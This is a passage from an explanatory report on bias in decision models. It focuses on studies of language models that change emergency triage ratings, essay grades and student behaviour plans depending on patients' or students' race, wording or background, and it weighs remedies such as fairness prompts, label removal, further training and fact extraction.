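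In the Ontario college case, McConvey and colleagues tested six adjustments that a college could make without changing the vendor's model. The adjustments moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing them. Two favoured groups that were already doing well, because the researchers' versions treated small groups as disadvantaged. The researchers call it "fairness theatre" when the measures on a college's dashboard improve but students are no better off. A school district that buys its early-warning system would probably face the same limits. It could still have an analyst compare the students the system missed across groups each term, and ask advisers to record whom they contacted and whether the contact helped.

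Many organisations never check whether their models are fair. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run the code designed to test whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's family-benefit fund said it had never audited its model for bias. In a survey of public health researchers, *From Awareness to Action* (2026), 81% reported little or no monitoring of fairness, although 84% would accept some loss of accuracy to make a model fairer.

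The EU's AI Act will require monitoring after launch for high-risk systems, which include some of these tools. A package of changes agreed in May 2026 postponed the compliance deadline to 2 December 2027, according to Galdón-Clavell.

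## Whether the remedies work for language models

Hospitals and schools also use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A nurse can paste in a patient's notes and ask how urgent the case is, and a teacher can ask for comments on an essay or for a plan to help a disruptive pupil.

Most of the remedies described so far suit a model that turns a fixed list of facts into a number, and they fit language models badly. A hospital can't reweight the training data, because the developer chose it and rarely shares it. It can't set a threshold for each group if the output is a paragraph of advice. One model also does many tasks, so a hospital that has checked the model's triage advice still knows little about the discharge letters it writes. Leaving out race or sex achieves less, because a language model can often infer them from a name, a dialect or other details.

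An institution can sometimes recover a score from a language model. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) describes asking a model for the probability that a patient needs emergency care and, separately, whether to send the patient there. With answers from many cases, the institution can estimate the probability threshold that best explains the model's advice. If that threshold is 10%, the model is in effect treating a missed emergency as nine times as bad as a needless visit, because at 10% there are nine needless visits for every real emergency. A hospital could compare the threshold across groups of patients, but it would still have to check the probabilities against real outcomes, since they come from the same model.

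### Changing one detail at a time

Auditors usually test a language model by submitting the same case several times, changing only one descriptor, such as the patient's race. If the answers differ consistently, the descriptor must have caused the difference. Auditors can run this test without access to the model's workings or records of what happened to real patients.

Testing language models for bias requires care because their answers to the same case can vary between runs. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten open models on 352 children's emergency visits. They dropped one model, MedGemma-4B-PT, from the comparison because it gave the same answer in all five runs for only 4% of cases, and that much random variation would have hidden any bias.

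Adding any label can also change a model's answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, changed its urgency rating in 16% of cases when the researchers added that the patient was White, and in 19% when they added that the patient spoke English. An auditor who compared only a "Black" version with an unlabelled one would therefore blame race for some changes that any label might have caused. It is better to compare the labels with each other. For example, the model moved 17% of cases to a more urgent level when the patient needed an interpreter, compared with 5% when the patient spoke English.

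The test shows that two answers differ, but not which one is right. It also changes only the label, while real patients' records differ in many other ways. If doctors write more sceptical notes about one group, a model that ignores race labels entirely can still miss more emergencies in that group.

### Emergency triage

In one of the largest tests of this kind, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, repeating each with 32 different patient backgrounds (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025). The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and were more likely to recommend no further tests for low-income patients.

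*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups. More care isn't necessarily better treatment, because patients don't benefit from invasive procedures or psychiatric assessments they don't need.

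Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether several models checking one another would cancel out such errors. They ran the test in October 2026 with 120 real emergency cases. Each team had five copies of one model. The copies first rated a case separately from 1 (most urgent) to 5, then read some of each other's answers over two rounds before the team settled on a rating.

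The researchers built each team from copies of one of five models (Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama) and connected the copies in one of four ways. In the first, every copy could read all the others. In the second, each copy could read only its neighbours in a ring, and in the third, only the one before it in a chain. In the fourth, the copies communicated through a central one. The researchers ran each of the 20 team designs three times. In 57 of the 60 runs, the team rated the Black version of the cases more urgent, on average, than the White version. In the other three, there was no difference.

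Discussion didn't remove the gap because all the copies leaned the same way. In 13 of the 20 designs, the gap was at least as large after the discussion as in the separate answers. (The 60 runs are weaker evidence than the number suggests, since they all used the same cases and the same five models.)

The gap was also small, at 0.02 to 0.07 levels. A gap of 0.07 would result if seven in every hundred Black patients moved up one level. The models' separate ratings differed from the recorded ones by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average, so ordinary mistakes were a much greater danger to patients of either race.

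In four of the five models, the extra urgency made ratings of the Black version slightly more accurate, because the models tended to underrate urgency in general. Wang and colleagues still consider the extra urgency a harm. Emergency departments have limited staff, so moving one patient up delays another, and unnecessary tests carry risks. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the tilt would be the right size to offset human triage that underrates Black patients.

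Staff would be unlikely to notice the problem by reading the models' explanations. When the researchers asked Qwen3 and Mistral for reasons, none of the 1,983 explanations for diverging decisions mentioned race.

Another study from October 2026 provides more evidence about harm to patients, because it compared the models' choices with what later happened to the patients. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how Philip Jarrett's team took emergency patients from two American hospitals and paired those who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, but only one of whom later deteriorated. The team asked three open models which patient should get priority, then added a detail to the record and asked again.

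Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that describing the sicker patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department turned the model's choice against that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatizing descriptions did more harm than neutral ones, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance caused no consistent harm.

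Some of those paired descriptions differ in medical facts as well as tone. In one pair, one patient is on maintenance treatment for opioid addiction and the other injected heroin that day, a difference a doctor would want to know about.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, isolated the effect of wording more cleanly. In May 2026 they tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on invented notes about four conditions that often attract stigma, such as sickle cell disease and obesity. The medical facts stayed the same, but a patient who "still has" severe pain in one version "is insisting" on it in another. A single sentence worded like the second version shifted the models towards less intensive treatment, and more such sentences shifted them further. The wording had a much larger effect than the patient's race, sex or age.

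Their scoring gives the most points to the most intensive option, which isn't always the best care. For example, an MRI scan and a referral to a surgeon may be too much for a sore knee. Still, the treatment shouldn't change when the medical facts are the same.

Not every test finds that identity affects a model's answers. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) summarizes a test of ChatGPT Health in which race and gender made no significant difference, although the tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. The test used 960 responses, too few to rule out a difference of a few percentage points.

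### When a difference is medically justified

Some illnesses are more common in one sex or age group, so a model can have a good reason to answer differently depending on a patient's sex or age. Aljohani and colleagues say that race, language, insurance and housing should not change a patient's urgency unless they alter the clinical facts. An ambulance crew's advance warning or a recent hospital stay might legitimately change the urgency.

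*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) describes a harder case. In June 2026, Wong gave three models the same account of two weeks of headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes, and ran each version 30 times. The table shows how often the models recommended the emergency room.

| Model | Men aged 25 | Women aged 25 | Men aged 65 | Women aged 65 |
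|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67% | 7% | 100% | 100% |

The models tended to diagnose young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), a build-up of pressure around the brain with no known cause, and were more likely to raise the possibility of a tumour in young men. IIH is in fact five to nine times as common in women as in men. It mostly affects women of childbearing age, which explains why the difference in the models' answers disappears at 65.

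Whether the gap is justified depends on which illnesses need emergency care. Suppose that among young people with these symptoms, 60% of women have IIH and 10% have a tumour, while 20% of men have IIH and 20% have a tumour. If only tumours are emergencies, men need the emergency room twice as often as women. If IIH is also an emergency, 70% of the women and 40% of the men need it, so the models' gap is in the wrong direction.

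Wong argues that both need urgent attention, because untreated IIH can permanently damage sight. The argument seems good, but the study doesn't include what clinicians would have advised. Some of the answers that recommended an ordinary appointment for women also recommended that it be prompt. And 30 runs on one set of symptoms can't show how the models handle other symptoms.

### Grades, feedback and behaviour plans

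In early tests of automated grading, researchers told the model who had written the essay. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review, describes one test in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical writing differently depending on the student's race, family income and type of school. In a newer demonstration, included in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), ChatGPT gave a third-grade essay a higher score when the prompt attributed it to a White student than when it attributed it to a Black one. Because the demonstration used only one essay, it shows that the problem can still happen but not how often.

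Even when teachers leave out a student's identity, the writing may reveal the student's background. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) used a collection of more than 25,000 essays to test GPT-4o, which could partly infer whether English was a student's first language. The model made larger scoring errors for non-native speakers when it correctly identified them as non-native. This doesn't prove that the identification caused the larger errors, because the essays with the most signs of a second language may be both the easiest to identify and the hardest to score.

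Jadhav (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, added grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing to 180 answers without changing their content. All three changes significantly affected the essay grades from both models tested. How unfair that is depends on the assignment, because a teacher of English composition may want to mark grammar, while a history teacher may care only about the argument.

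Bias in written feedback can take the form of more praise for some students. In *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), language models commented on the same essays with different descriptions of the student. They gave more praise and less constructive criticism when the student was described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female or having a learning disability. Students might enjoy these comments but would learn less from them.

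In behaviour plans, the reported difference went against Black students. *AI Teacher Assistants*, a risk assessment by the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, covers tools that write such plans. The testers asked Google Gemini and MagicSchool for plans for 50 white and 50 Black students, and the plans for white students were more positive and less critical, according to CSBA's *Research highlights areas of concern with AI teacher assistants*. Privacy International's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* reports that the tools suggested calming the situation for students with white-sounding names and "immediate" responses for those with Black-sounding names. The companies said they couldn't reproduce the results.

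EdSurge's *More Schools Are Considering Education-Focused AI Tools* (2025) reports that each behaviour plan seemed harmless on its own, and that the pattern appeared only when the testers compared many plans. A teacher who carefully checks every plan could therefore miss it. Common Sense Media advises teachers not to use AI for behaviour plans, partly because the tools have so little information about the child.

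When software that claims to detect AI-written text gives a false positive, a student can be accused of cheating. Many detectors look for predictable wording. Students writing in a second language may rely on common words and simple sentences, so a detector could mistake their work for a machine's. A school could check for this bias by running the detector on essays that students wrote under supervision and comparing false positive rates by first language. It would have to repeat the check as detectors and chatbots change.

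Survey evidence is weaker. Klein (2024) reports that 20% of Black teenagers in the US said someone had wrongly identified their work as AI-generated, compared with 10% of Latino and 7% of white teenagers. These figures rely on the students' own accounts, and some of the difference may come from teachers' suspicions rather than from detection software.

### Telling the model to be fair

Adding an instruction to the prompt takes almost no work, and *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review of earlier studies, called prompt changes promising. The 2026 tests are less encouraging. Jadhav instructed the models not to let style affect the grades. For triage, Aljohani and colleagues instructed the models to consider only clinical severity and to ignore details such as race, language, insurance and housing. Adding such details still changed between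 5% and 41% of ratings, depending on the model.

Wang and colleagues added a fairness instruction to the step where a team makes its final decision. This changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 levels and sometimes widened it. Asking every copy of the model to recognize and correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 designs. For Phi-4, the average gap grew from 0.033 to 0.078 levels. The instruction may have drawn attention to race, but the experiment can't confirm that.

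Making a model reason longer before it answers seems to help somewhat. Huang and colleagues found that this reduced the effect of stigmatizing language but did not remove it, and that it helped less when a note contained many stigmatizing phrases. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well. They tested both methods only on the most affected model for each condition.

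### Removing identity, or mixing it

Deleting a patient's race works only if it happens early enough. When Wang and colleagues removed every mention of race just before the final decision, the gap hardly changed, because the copies had already given patients slightly different urgency ratings based on race. Leaving race out from the start eliminated the gap and kept accuracy about the same.

The difference between the Black and White versions had to disappear once race was removed, because the two versions were then the same text. Real patients' records would still contain other clues to race. Zhang (*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, 2026) examined 32 details that can act as proxies, and Wang and colleagues cite this study as evidence that bias can survive the removal of explicit labels. Age and sex are also harder to leave out than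 race, because doctors need them for many diagnoses.

Deleting labels also leaves stigmatizing language in place. A hospital could use another model to find it. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* reports that Llama-3 8B, after further training, correctly classified 97.2% of intensive-care notes. If 5% of notes contained such language and the error rate were the same for both kinds of note, about a third of the flagged notes would be false alarms. The hospital would also have to rewrite the correctly flagged notes without losing medical facts, which models did poorly in tests by Huang and colleagues.

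Another approach is to use several identities at once. Wang and colleagues gave each of the five copies in a team a different version of the patient: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or with no race stated. Because the team made only one decision, the researchers measured the remaining difference between the copies that saw the Black version and those that saw the White one. This difference shrank by 67% to 94% when every copy could read all the others, but it grew in three of the five models in the chain, where each copy read only the one before it.

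A hospital could also run the whole system once for each version and average the results. This guarantees the same answer whatever the label, but it requires several runs per patient. Like deleting the label, it doesn't remove clues elsewhere in the notes.

### Further training

Further training on the task produced one of the clearest improvements. Aljohani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 117,000 case summaries, each labeled with the urgency level a nurse had assigned, and on 245 cases written by experts. Adding a nonclinical or contextual detail changed 16.0% of the model's urgency ratings before this training and 5.3% afterwards. The rate was far higher for much larger models without the training, including GPT-OSS-120B (40.8%) and MedGemma-27B-IT (41.2%), which was designed for medicine.

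A model could achieve this by ignoring everything added to a case, so the researchers also added real danger signs. The trained model rated every case as more urgent when the child was having a seizure, and 93% of cases as more urgent when the child was struggling to breathe and low on oxygen.

The model still lowered the urgency of 10.5% of cases when the added detail was that the patient had arrived during a busy night or weekend. It also lowered urgency more often for children from prosperous neighbourhoods (5.1%) than for those from deprived ones (1.1%). The differences between racial labels were smaller. The model raised or lowered the urgency in 4.8% of cases when the patient was labelled White and 4.3% when the patient was labelled Black.

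The model learned from nurses' decisions, and Aljohani and colleagues cite studies in which nurses' ratings differed by race, language and insurance. A model can therefore give consistent answers when a descriptor changes and still underrate children whose symptoms nurses tend to play down. The changed-descriptor test would not reveal this. Detecting it would require comparing the model's answers with what later happened to the children, as Jarrett's team did for adults.

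### Changing the model's internal numbers

A developer can also try to remove information about a group from inside the model. A language model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers. The developer runs many pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's race, averages the difference between the lists for the two cases in each pair, and subtracts that average when the model handles new cases.

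Like deleting race late in a team's discussion, this could fail because the model may already have turned race into a judgement about urgency by the time the developer intervenes. The subtraction could also remove useful information, since numbers that distinguish women from men may help the model consider pregnancy. A developer would need to repeat the changed-descriptor test and also checks such as adding a seizure to a case. A hospital that uses a closed model through a vendor can't try the subtraction because it has no access to the numbers.

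### Using the model only to extract facts

An institution can use a language model to extract facts rather than make a judgement. The model reads the notes and fills in a form with details such as blood pressure, earlier admissions and reported pain, and a conventional model calculates a risk score from the form. The institution can then check calibration, compare error rates or change the label, as with any other score. The review of primary-care tools discussed earlier counted extracting facts from doctors' notes among the more promising remedies.

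The form should collect facts rather than opinions. In the triage teams, bias passed from one step to the next through ratings and test orders that each looked reasonable. Even a factual field can be biased if, for example, the model misses severe pain more often when a doctor has written that the patient "claims" to have it.

Suppose the notes describe severe pain in 100 patients in each of two groups, and the model records it for 95 in one group and 85 in the other. The risk score then treats 15 people in the second group as if they had no severe pain. Staff can find this error by comparing a sample of notes from each group with the forms, which is much easier than deciding what the right triage advice would have been.
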